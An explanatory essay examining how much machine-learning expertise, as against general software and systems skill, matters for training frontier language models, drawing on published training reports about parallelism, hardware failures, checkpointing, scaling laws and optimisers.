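# How much machine-learning expertise matters for building frontier AI systems, compared with general software skill

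## What the question asks and what building a frontier model involves

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples and, after further training, can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Building one takes computing power, data and people. Some of the people come from machine learning (ML), the field that studies programs which learn from data. Others are software engineers who can write and debug programs of any kind but had never trained a model before they took the job. Who can build a frontier system, meaning a model at or near the best general capability available at a given date, depends partly on how much that difference matters. If good engineers can learn the ML they need on the job, any organisation with enough money has a chance. Otherwise, the supply of people who have done the work before limits who can build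 one, and rich newcomers have to bid for them.

Around 2022, people who followed the field asked whether a newcomer with plenty of money could match OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading laboratories. They reasoned that, in theory, a newcomer needs a decent dataset, a decent algorithm and a great deal of computing power, all of which money can buy. But the two laboratories had also built up know-how, working habits, internal tools and relationships with other organisations, which are harder to buy and hard for outsiders even to see.

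One answer was that experience in ML counts for less than experience in other fields of software. It rested on two examples. EleutherAI, a group of gifted amateurs with little money, had trained a model of 20 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had built the infrastructure for training large models from scratch in under a year. The same answer included a prediction that the established laboratories' advantage would grow as ML became more complicated, which seems to conflict with the claim that ML experience counts for less.

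The two examples support different claims. EleutherAI's model is evidence that people with little experience can train a fairly large model, though it was less than a twentieth the size of PaLM, which Google published in 2022. Anthropic's founders had done the work before. Their speed suggests that a laboratory's code is not much of a barrier to people who already know how to write it, but leaves open whether a team of beginners could have done the same in a year, or in three. Going further requires looking at the work itself, because "building a model" covers very different kinds of jobs.

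### The stages of the work

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a chain of training stages, each of which starts from the model saved by the previous stage. A good deal of work comes before the first stage.

Building a frontier model starts with collecting web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, filtering out what is useless, and deciding how much of each kind to train on. For the first training stage of its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained on a mix of 6 trillion (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Most of the collecting and cleaning is large-scale programming. Setting the proportions calls for ML researchers, because nobody can tell from reading the text which mix will produce the better model.

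The team next needs a cluster and training code. A single chip could not do the calculation in a reasonable time, so the team uses hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) on a fast network, with software that divides each step of the calculation among them and combines the results. This is mostly work for engineers who specialise in such machines. Imbue, whose small team of researchers and engineers trained a 70-billion-parameter model in a few months, published a guide to its set-up that runs from bringing up the cluster and installing the operating system to automatic recovery from errors during training. Teams seldom have to write all the software themselves because free training frameworks exist, but the most established ones are large. Megatron-LM has 269,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that beginners will find it hard to extend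 and debug.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, wrote the playbook about its own training of SmolLM3, a model of 3 billion parameters, and the document is unusually frank about what went wrong. It also gives figures for the third stage, the small experiments. Before the main run, researchers train small models, or train the full-sized model briefly, and change one thing at a time to see what helps. A standard experiment at Hugging Face trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs. The team ran more than a hundred experiments over the project. Experiments and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the 276,480 used for the main run. This work produces a recipe, the full set of choices for a training run, including the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts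 the parameters), its settings and the schedule.

Developers then pretrain the model, which means training it to predict the next token. This is the first and usually the largest training stage; for SmolLM3, it occupied 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Once the run has started, staff mostly watch it and step in when something breaks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 24 people with "training run babysitting" for the main model's pretraining. Many developers now add another stage, often called mid-training, in which they train the model on better-chosen data and increase the length of text it can handle at once.

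A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Researchers show the model worked examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. This stage involves a wider range of occupations. OpenAI's list of core contributors to it for GPT-4 includes a lead for the reward model (the program that does the scoring), engineers for data collection, two product managers and an operations manager for human data. Organising the people who produce that data does not obviously require an ML degree or programming skill.

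Finally, evaluation goes on throughout the project. The Olmo developers built a set of tests to guide their decisions while the base model was still in development. For GPT-4, OpenAI had eight people investigating contamination, or whether test questions had got into the training data and made the scores meaningless. Some faults show up only when someone talks to the model. Hugging Face's staff discovered this way that an ordinary bug in their data-processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, from the post-training data without causing a crash.

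How much these jobs are divided among different people depends on the size of the team. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) lists who did what, and the same four people appear under model architecture, cluster benchmarking, distributed training and emergency debugging of the run. A separate and somewhat larger group gathered the data. In a team like that, nobody could work only as an ML researcher or only as an engineer.

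OpenAI had enough people to specialise. It named eighteen core contributors to the pretraining of GPT-4. Judging by their titles, ten were responsible for infrastructure, speed, stability or correctness, including the leads for supercomputing, throughput, hardware correctness, and uptime and stability. Seven worked on optimisation, architecture or data, and one was the execution lead. Once the run was under way, people from different specialties looked after it together. The "babysitting" list for that work includes all fourteen people listed for distributed training infrastructure and seven of the fifteen listed for optimisation and architecture.

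The credits show that a large part of the effort goes into work that a description of the algorithm would leave out. They don't show that frontier work is more than half engineering, because a listed role describes a person's task but not their training. A throughput lead, for example, may have spent ten years in ML. The lists also don't show how long each person worked on the project.

### What separates one skill from another

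*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), a study of Microsoft teams by researchers at the company, identifies three ways ML work differs from other software work. Managing and versioning data is much harder than the equivalent in other software. Adapting and reusing models takes skills that software teams don't usually have. And the parts of an ML system are hard to treat as separate modules, because models can be entangled with one another and improving one part doesn't always reduce the system's errors. The study is old, and it concerned products that use ML rather than the training of giant models. But the entanglement it describes is a good reason to expect that habits from ordinary software, where an engineer can test each part alone, will only partly carry over.

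Five kinds of skill need keeping apart, and SmolLM3 supplies a task for each.

*General software skill* is the ability to design, write, test and debug software of any kind, without training in machine learning. For example, a good programmer with no knowledge of machine learning could have found the fault that repeatedly slowed training during the SmolLM3 run. The engineers reproduced the slowdowns on a single machine and found that they shrank when the planned run was shorter. That led them to the program that feeds data to the chips, which was building a single huge index that kept growing.

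*Systems engineering* is specialist work on clusters, networks, chips and fault recovery. The same run had slowed down earlier for a different reason. The run's 24 terabytes of data had pushed a storage system shared by several teams to its limit, and the system had begun moving files to slower storage in the middle of training. The team copied the data onto every machine's local disks and kept a spare machine loaded and ready to replace a broken one without delay. Solving this requires knowing how storage behaves under the load of hundreds of chips, which most programmers have had no reason to learn, but it doesn't require knowing ML.

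*ML expertise* is knowledge specific to machine learning, and it has three layers. The first, *published knowledge*, is what a person can learn from papers, textbooks and open code. One example is knowing that a model of 1 billion parameters will train reasonably well with a learning rate of 0.0005 (the size of the adjustment the optimiser makes at each step), and that the rate should rise gradually to that value over the first couple of thousand steps. A systems engineer could keep every chip in the cluster busy without knowing whether that rate was reasonable, but anyone can look it up because Hugging Face published the settings it used.

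*Scale experience* means having trained models with billions of parameters before, including runs that went wrong. After about 1 trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 seemed healthy, with its errors falling and its test scores rising. But the team noticed that the scores were lower than its previous model's at the same point in training, even though that model had little more than half as many parameters. The cause was that the chips sharing the model had all started from the same random seed, when each should have had its own. The team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed, a change of a line or two, and restarted the run from the beginning. Any programmer could have written the fix, but the hard part was suspecting a problem, which the team did because it had an earlier run to compare with.

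People also learn from experience when to leave a training run alone. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations about the training of that model, a member of the OpenAI team says that a run looks really bad and then turns out fine probably about half the time.

*Research judgement*, often called "research taste" in the field, is skill at choosing which experiments to run and which results to trust. A published paper had recommended that code make up a quarter of the training data, on the grounds that it helps a model with much besides programming. Hugging Face tried that proportion, saw marked losses on English tests, and settled on a tenth. The recommendation was public knowledge, but it took judgement to decide that this one, out of hundreds, was worth testing on a limited budget, and then to trust a short experiment over the paper.

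The boundaries between the layers shift, because experience of training at scale becomes published knowledge when someone writes it down. The Allen Institute for AI went further with Olmo 3 and released every intermediate version of the model, which gives a team with no earlier run of its own something to compare against. Much of the dispute is about how much experience is passed on this way. Hugging Face, which has published more than most, still describes training as learning by doing, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

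### Three versions of the question

Someone who asks whether ML expertise matters may have any of three things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

One question is what a team needs to train a large model at all. The team can be small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, if they had enough computing power. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for GPT-4.5, thought that five to ten people could remake GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of similar quality, with far fewer people by reusing work from the GPT-4.5 programme. Both estimates come from people who have trained such models several times and already have working code, so they don't show that any small team could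 do it.

Reaching the frontier is different because the standard moves. Llama 3 and GPT-4 were near the front when they came out, but a team that rebuilt either of them today would have a model far behind the best. It would not even be a near-frontier model, meaning a large and useful one that trails the best of its date by months or by a clear margin. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that doing something becomes "immensely easier" once you know that someone else has done it. A lab at the frontier has neither that assurance nor a recipe to copy, and it may need new engineering as well. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the same software stack as GPT-4, partly because no single cluster was large enough and the training had to run across several.

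On this view, the 2022 answer is less contradictory than it looked. Experience could matter little for training a fairly large model even as the established laboratories extended their lead, if the lead grew because of experience with large-scale training and research judgement that a team needs only near the frontier.

The remaining version of the question is which extra hire would help a leading laboratory most. Such a laboratory already employs people with all of these skills, so the answer depends on which skill is scarce, not on which is essential. If researchers have good ideas but wait weeks for working code, another strong engineer would help more than another researcher. If the code is ready but experiments are waiting for chips, the laboratory gains more from someone who can judge which experiments to drop.

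## Keeping a large training run going

Machine-learning expertise might seem to matter little once pretraining has begun. The researchers have already settled the training recipe, and the team has to run an enormous computation on machines that keep breaking down.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The program then works backwards through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. The largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, was trained on batches of 16 million tokens for most of its pretraining.

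### Why one chip is not enough

The first obstacle is memory. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to match OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). As *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes, the team stored the parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, or 350 gigabytes in all. Gradients of the same precision take another 350 gigabytes. The optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which the team stored as 32-bit numbers, adding 8 bytes per parameter, or 1,400 gigabytes. The total is 2,100 gigabytes, and each of Meta's chips had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the team needed at least 27 chips to hold all of this, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Many teams also keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which would add 700 gigabytes.

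Time is the other obstacle. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to pretrain the 405-billion-parameter model, and each chip performed about 400 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. The 16,384 chips Meta used could finish in about 67 days if they never stopped.

### Dividing the work

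Developers have four main ways to divide a model and its data among chips, and each requires the chips to exchange something different.

With *data parallelism*, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies add their gradients together so they all make the same change to their parameters. This saves time but not memory, because every copy is complete. In the "fully sharded" version, which Meta used for OPT-175B, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser state, and fetches the other slices when the calculation reaches them.

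*Tensor parallelism* splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips have to combine their partial results within every layer before the calculation can continue. They exchange data so often that developers usually keep the split inside a single server, where the connections are fastest.

*Pipeline parallelism* places successive blocks of layers on different chips. A chip passes its results to the next one on the way forward and passes gradients back on the return. There is much less traffic, but chips at the end of the line have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers therefore feed the batch through in small pieces. The ratio of idle time to working time is

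(p − 1) / (v × m)

where p is the number of stages in the pipeline, m the number of pieces and v the number of separate blocks that each chip holds. With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one block per chip, the chips would stand idle for almost as long as they worked (15/16). Giving each chip four smaller blocks from different parts of the model brings the ratio down to 15/64, or 23%, at the price of more messages.

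*Expert parallelism* applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts. At each of these layers, the chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts, which then send the results back. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

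Developers usually combine these methods. For Llama 3, eight chips in one server shared each layer's matrices, sixteen such groups formed a pipeline, and the resulting 128 chips held one copy of the model. Meta ran 128 copies in parallel, using all 16,384 chips. The arrangement depends on the network, because messages take longer to travel between distant chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta cluster in which a message between two buildings takes thirty times as long as one within a rack. Only data parallelism runs between buildings there, because it can tolerate the delay.

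Good numbers for such a layout were so hard to find that Meta's engineers wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed. They also removed one layer from each of the first and last stages of the pipeline, which had extra work to do. The choice is simpler at a smaller scale. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how EleutherAI trained its 20-billion-parameter model on twelve servers with eight chips each. EleutherAI split the matrices two ways and the layers four ways, so that one copy of the model filled one server and only the gradients had to travel between servers.

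### How much of the hardware's speed a team gets

Chips that wait for one another do no useful work. Engineers measure the result as utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a run achieves:

utilisation = FLOP per second that each chip performs for the model / peak FLOP per second of the chip

A common estimate for the top line is 6 × parameters × tokens processed per second, divided by the number of chips. EleutherAI's team reached 117 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) per chip, on chips with a peak of 312, so its utilisation was 117/312, or about 0.38. OPT-175B reached 147 teraFLOP/s on the same type of chip, a utilisation of 0.47. Llama 3 achieved between 0.38 and 0.43 on newer chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 0.55 for MegaScale, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used to train models on 12,288 chips.

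These figures are only roughly comparable, because developers count operations differently. Google, for example, reported PaLM's utilisation as 46% or 58%, depending on the method. Even so, a volunteer group came surprisingly close to Meta's later figure. Its task was somewhat easier, since it had 96 chips to coordinate and Meta had 16,384. Llama 3's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192, because each copy of the model then processed less data in each step.

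A team at 0.38 needs about 45% more chip time than one at 0.55 for the same training. This is expensive, but a team that can pay for the extra time can still finish.

### When machines fail

In ordinary training, all the chips must finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one broken chip can halt the whole run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip Meta used to train Llama 3, fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. In a cluster of 100,000 such chips, one would fail every half hour.

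Meta published a logbook of the problems it met while training OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, giving outsiders an unusually close view of a large training run. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and restarted from saved work. The team replaced more than 100 servers and estimated from this that another 70 or more restarts had happened automatically. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports over 40 interruptions in one two-week period. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the logbook, reports that the job was running between 52% and 59% of the time.

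Two years later, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. It had planned 47, for example to update software on the machines. Of the 419 unplanned interruptions, faulty chips caused 148, the chips' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. But only three interruptions required significant manual work, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

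A repeated Meta training job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, according to more recent figures from Salpekar and colleagues. If each server held eight chips, as in Llama 3's cluster, that is about nine interruptions a day, only slightly more than Llama 3 had on half as many chips.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
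| OPT-175B (published 2022) | 992 | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months | 52–59% |
| Llama 3 405B (published 2024) | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Meta's 32,000-chip job (published 2026) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |

The last column doesn't measure exactly the same thing in every row, but the trend is clear. Interruptions remained frequent, but runs lost less time to them because software took over noticing failures, replacing machines and restarting. *HLAT* (2024), about a smaller project that trained models on Amazon's own chips, shows the effect more directly. It reports that an experimental run without automatic recovery was up 78% of the time, while the main run with automatic recovery was up 99% of the time.

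### How often to save

Automatic recovery depends on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimiser's state and the run's position in the training data. After a failure, the chips go back to the latest one and repeat whatever they had done since. A team that saves too seldom loses a lot of work with each failure, while one that saves too often spends its time saving. Operators of large computers have used a rule for the best interval since the 1970s:

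T = √(2 × C × M)

Here T is the time between checkpoints, C is how long each save pauses the calculation, and M is the average time between failures. The rule comes from adding two losses. Saving takes a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, so failures waste a fraction T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two fractions are equal.

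Llama 3's training run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, so M, the average time between interruptions, was about 3.1 hours, or 11,100 seconds. If each save holds up the run for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × 30 × 11,100, or about 816 seconds, a little under 14 minutes. The run then loses about 7% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. Saving only once an hour would raise the loss to 17%. If engineers could cut each save to 3 seconds, the best interval would fall to just over 4 minutes and the loss to 2.3%.

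The calculation also shows why a newcomer with a modest cluster has an easier time. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. If each save took 30 seconds, such a job would lose under 5% of its time. The calculation doesn't depend on what the chips are computing, so an engineer who had run weather simulations on a supercomputer would already know the rule.

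The rule leaves out restart time, which grows with the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that just opening the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes, and failures came every 18 minutes, so the chips would have done useful work for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. Failures were also more frequent than a newcomer might have guessed by scaling up the rate from the 32,000-chip job, which gives one about every 50 minutes, again assuming eight chips per server.

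Meta made it possible for each copy of the model to restart separately. Each copy runs on thousands of chips, and when one chip fails, only its copy restarts while the others continue. The returning copy downloads the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, which leaves it with the same parameters as the rest. Each failure then held up training for 3 minutes, and the useful share rose to 80%. Epoch AI is also optimistic, arguing that keeping checkpoints in the chips' own memory would allow training to grow beyond millions of chips. On both accounts, engineering can contain hardware failures, though the work is far from routine at the largest scale.

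### What open software provides

Few teams have to work all this out for themselves. Nvidia's Megatron-LM supplies tensor and pipeline parallelism, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed spreads the optimiser's state over many chips. EleutherAI built its training code on both. Even Meta combined its own open software for sharded data parallelism with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism to train OPT-175B. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* credits the run's speed to this combination, which was about 17% faster than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. Training became faster and more stable when Meta's team moved to a newer version of Megatron-LM partway through.

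The early tools were still hard to use. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's model, said he was glad to have them and that Megatron-LM was really fast, but he found them frustrating and slow to extend. They also left users to recover from failures themselves. As late as March 2024, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because existing frameworks couldn't do it automatically. The software behind *HLAT* could, but a team without such software can still handle many failures with simple measures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips with hardware trouble almost every week, which the team handled by keeping four spare servers and restarting from a recent checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about models trained with Nvidia's NeMo framework, notes that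 staff had to resubmit the job after every error, but that the cluster's ordinary scheduling program could be set up to do most of this.

By the mid-2020s, a newcomer could download most of the software needed for a run on a few hundred chips. The largest runs still need more than the public tools provide. Meta trained Llama 3 with a modified version of Nvidia's communication library, and for runs on 100,000 chips it wrote a new protocol for exchanging gradients, because the standard library couldn't drop a failed machine and keep running.

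### Who can do the work

In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated what share of a team does this work. He went through the published credits for models comparable to GPT-3 and counted everyone listed under training infrastructure, model parallelism, model scaling or training efficiency. On average these "infrastructure engineering contributors" made up about 40% of the team. He calculated a 90% interval from the spread among the projects, but thought it too narrow and widened it by judgement to 15–60%.

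The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Cottier counted names rather than hours, and he said his main doubt was whether he had chosen the most useful category. OpenAI's credits for pretraining GPT-4 fall near the top of his range. BLOOM, a large model from an open collaboration led by Hugging Face, suggests a lower figure. Its lead engineer told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked on modelling but probably only three on engineering and production, though a team that needs few infrastructure engineers may still be unable to do without them.

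Like the GPT-4 credits, the 40% figure is based on what people worked on, not what they were trained in. Looking at the tasks themselves is a better way to judge who could do them.

A good deal of the work requires only general software skill. Restart scripts, monitoring, spare machines and the handling of checkpoint files are familiar problems to anyone who has run a large online service. Some of Meta's preparation for 100,000 chips was similar. Its engineers couldn't regularly test their code on a cluster that large, so they wrote a program that simulated one on ordinary processors. It showed that the copies would take 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The simulation often skipped the model's arithmetic entirely, which suggests that this part of the work depends little on knowing ML.

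Systems engineering becomes necessary when a fault involves the behaviour of the whole cluster. One slow chip can hold back thousands of others, and the symptom may appear far from the cause. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that reconstructs which chips are waiting for which. In test runs with about 1,500 deliberately introduced faults, it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Writing such a tool takes deep knowledge of networks and communication libraries, and an ML researcher would probably be no better at it than a web developer.

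Engineers who know supercomputers can apparently learn the rest of what a large training run requires. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is course material for such engineers, who may never have trained a language model at scale, and it covers failed machines, checkpoints and automatic restarts. The laboratory evidently thinks teaching can close the gap, though the course's existence doesn't prove that its students succeed. A company can also rent a cluster from a firm that employs people with these skills.

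### Faults that only look wrong to some people

Failures that stop the run are easier to handle because everyone notices them, but some faulty chips return a wrong number and keep running. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects company disclosures about this "silent data corruption". Meta blamed it for six interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while Gemini was training.

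On Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical faults caused 37 of 678 interruptions, or 5.5%, and automation often couldn't deal with them. The team traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Once the engineers knew which parameters were wrong, they could look up which machine held them. They also wrote a test that runs identical training on one server several times and compares the saved results, which should match exactly. A careful engineer with no ML background could use that test, but somebody first had to notice that the model was behaving oddly, and some of these faults showed up only in evaluations of the model.

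Mistakes in the code can be just as hard to notice. Black and colleagues found that an oversight had made their model normalise its internal values in two separate ways instead of the intended one. They noticed too late to restart, though small experiments later suggested that it had made no difference. A programmer could find the discrepancy by comparing the code with the design, but deciding whether it justifies throwing away weeks of training takes ML expertise. The same was true of SmolLM3's identical random seeds.

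Judgement matters most when training goes wrong but nothing is broken. During the training of OPT-175B, the loss repeatedly began to climb when it should have been falling. The team could rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but it had to decide how far back to go. It learned to pick a checkpoint after which the values in the last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. It also tried a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall, and switched back. An engineer following the ordinary procedure for a failed job would have restarted from the latest checkpoint, and might have run into the same trouble again. Intervening at every irregularity would also be a mistake, because more than 86% of sudden rises in the loss lasted for a single step in the runs that *HLAT* describes.

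Only a small part of keeping a run going depends on this knowledge, but a team that lacks it can waste weeks of computing on a model without noticing that it has gone wrong. A better training method can also reduce the need for it. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop the loss from diverging, even though the model was more than twice the size of OPT-175B. The people who chose the training method had dealt with much of the problem before the run began.

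## Choosing a training method that works at scale

A team has to choose a training recipe before it can see how that recipe performs at full size. For SmolLM3, one full run cost as much as 960 of the team's standard small experiments. Comparing two recipes at full size would double that cost, and a recipe contains dozens of choices. Researchers therefore compare the options on small models and hope that the best one will also be best on the large model. How much ML expertise a project needs depends on how often small-scale results fail to hold at full size, and on whether a team could anticipate those failures from the published literature.

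### Predicting a large run from small ones

Small experiments are useful because a model's loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula for this fall in the paper that introduced their Chinchilla model. They had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and they fitted a curve to the results:

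L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the predicted loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

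OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. For those values the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

The shortage of data cost GPT-3 about four times as much as its limited size did, which suggests that OpenAI had made the model too large for its data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, or 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The cheapest combination that reaches the same loss has about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

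1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00

This takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much.

To see why this combination needs the least compute, suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller and trains it on 1% more text, which leaves the compute unchanged. This lowers the loss as long as β × B/D^β is larger than α × A/N^α, and the two are equal at the best split. They were 0.070 and 0.021 for GPT-3, and both are 0.048 for the smaller model.

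This finding therefore cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 by a factor of three, and anyone could use it for free because DeepMind had published it. It also made the engineering easier, because the smaller model fits in the memory of three chips instead of 27 when stored the way Meta stored OPT-175B. But the developer has to find four times as much text. Meta published OPT-175B two months after DeepMind's paper, but it had copied GPT-3's size, so it had already paid for the older, more expensive split between model size and training text.

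### Why small experiments mislead

OpenAI had fitted its own scaling laws in 2020 and reached a different conclusion, that developers should put most of any increase in compute into a larger model and much less into more data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarise the flaws that later researchers found in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI had used models that were too small, left some of the parameters out of the count, and raised the learning rate over the same number of steps in every run, whatever its size. Its advice was about as good as DeepMind's within the range it tested, and became worse only as models grew beyond that range. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a typical notable model of 2023 would have needed 3.7 times as much compute under the old advice, though they add that nobody knows which developers followed it.

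The same study shows how a small test can undervalue a good idea. It compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the compute of 2023, the ratio between the LSTM and an early Transformer was 352. A researcher who had seen only the first comparison would have correctly preferred the Transformer but could not have known how large its advantage would become. An idea can also lose at small scale and win at large scale, in which case a researcher relying on the small test would reject the better method.

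Alex Paino of OpenAI has said that many ideas "look good at small scale" and then fail on a large model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes him and gives an example of the reverse. Training a model to reason at length before answering would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became one of the most valuable steps for models of GPT-4's size.

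Small-scale tests of training data can mislead in the same way. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from strict filtering, but a large model needs so much text that strict filtering leaves too little, and the developer has to repeat the same documents many times. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suspect that large models do better with a bigger and dirtier collection. In their own small tests, the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers and legal opinions, did much worse than a far smaller, plain set of web pages, but they expect the order to reverse at larger scale.

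Ideas that work well separately may help less when combined. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the gains predicted a total of 21.7 times, but a model with all of them gained 7.9 times. Improvements can also conflict in a real training system, where one may need data in a format that another avoids for speed. Choosing between them is easier for someone who understands both the mathematics and the code.

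### Settings that carry over to a larger model

Researchers have turned some of this judgement into procedure. The learning rate is the best example. A rate that suits a small model is usually too high for a large one, so for years researchers had to guess the right value or pay for trial runs at each size. *Hyperparameter transfer* lets them tune the setting on a small model and carry it over to a large one. The best-known method is maximal update parametrisation (μP).

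Each output of a layer is a sum over all of the layer's inputs. Adam moves every parameter by roughly the same amount in a step, and these small movements tend to push the output in the same direction, so a layer with 32 times as many inputs changes its output about 32 times as much. μP cancels this effect by dividing the learning rate for these parameters by the layer's width. A team that finds the best rate on a model 256 units wide can train one 8,192 units wide by dividing the rate for its inner layers by 32. μP has similar rules for the other layers and for the parameters' random starting values.

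Deriving these rules took mathematical insight, but a programmer can apply them in an afternoon. The basic version deals with width, but the best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts. Patel and Han, who trained recipes from several different years, tried a range of rates at five combinations of model size and data and fitted a formula to the best ones. They could skip this for the most recent recipe, OLMo 2, because the Allen Institute for AI had published the right values for small models. Without such help, a newcomer can make serious mistakes. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with one older optimiser at any batch size above 128, and they acknowledge that better settings might have changed some of their comparisons.

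### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Adam and its close variant AdamW were the standard optimisers for nearly a decade. The first serious alternative came from a public contest, in which entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting record was 45 minutes. The contest's description on Trendshift, a site that follows open-source projects, gives a later record of 3 minutes, and the blogger varunneal gives one of about 2.2 minutes. A three-minute attempt uses 0.4 GPU-hours, so almost anyone can afford to try an idea.

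*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser of the same name that improved the contest's training speed by a factor of 1.35. Adam adjusts each parameter according to its own history, while Muon treats each matrix in the model's inner layers as a whole. A typical gradient pushes a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely in the rest, and Muon evens this out. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the push in each. Muon sets all the strengths to one, so the update becomes UVᵀ. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which the chips do quickly.

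A good result on a model of 124 million parameters was little reason to risk a large run on Muon. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested it on larger models, and *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems that come up. The parameters could grow too large for the 16-bit number format to store precisely enough. Muon also works only on matrices, so Adam still had to train the remaining parameters, which left the team with two learning rates to tune.

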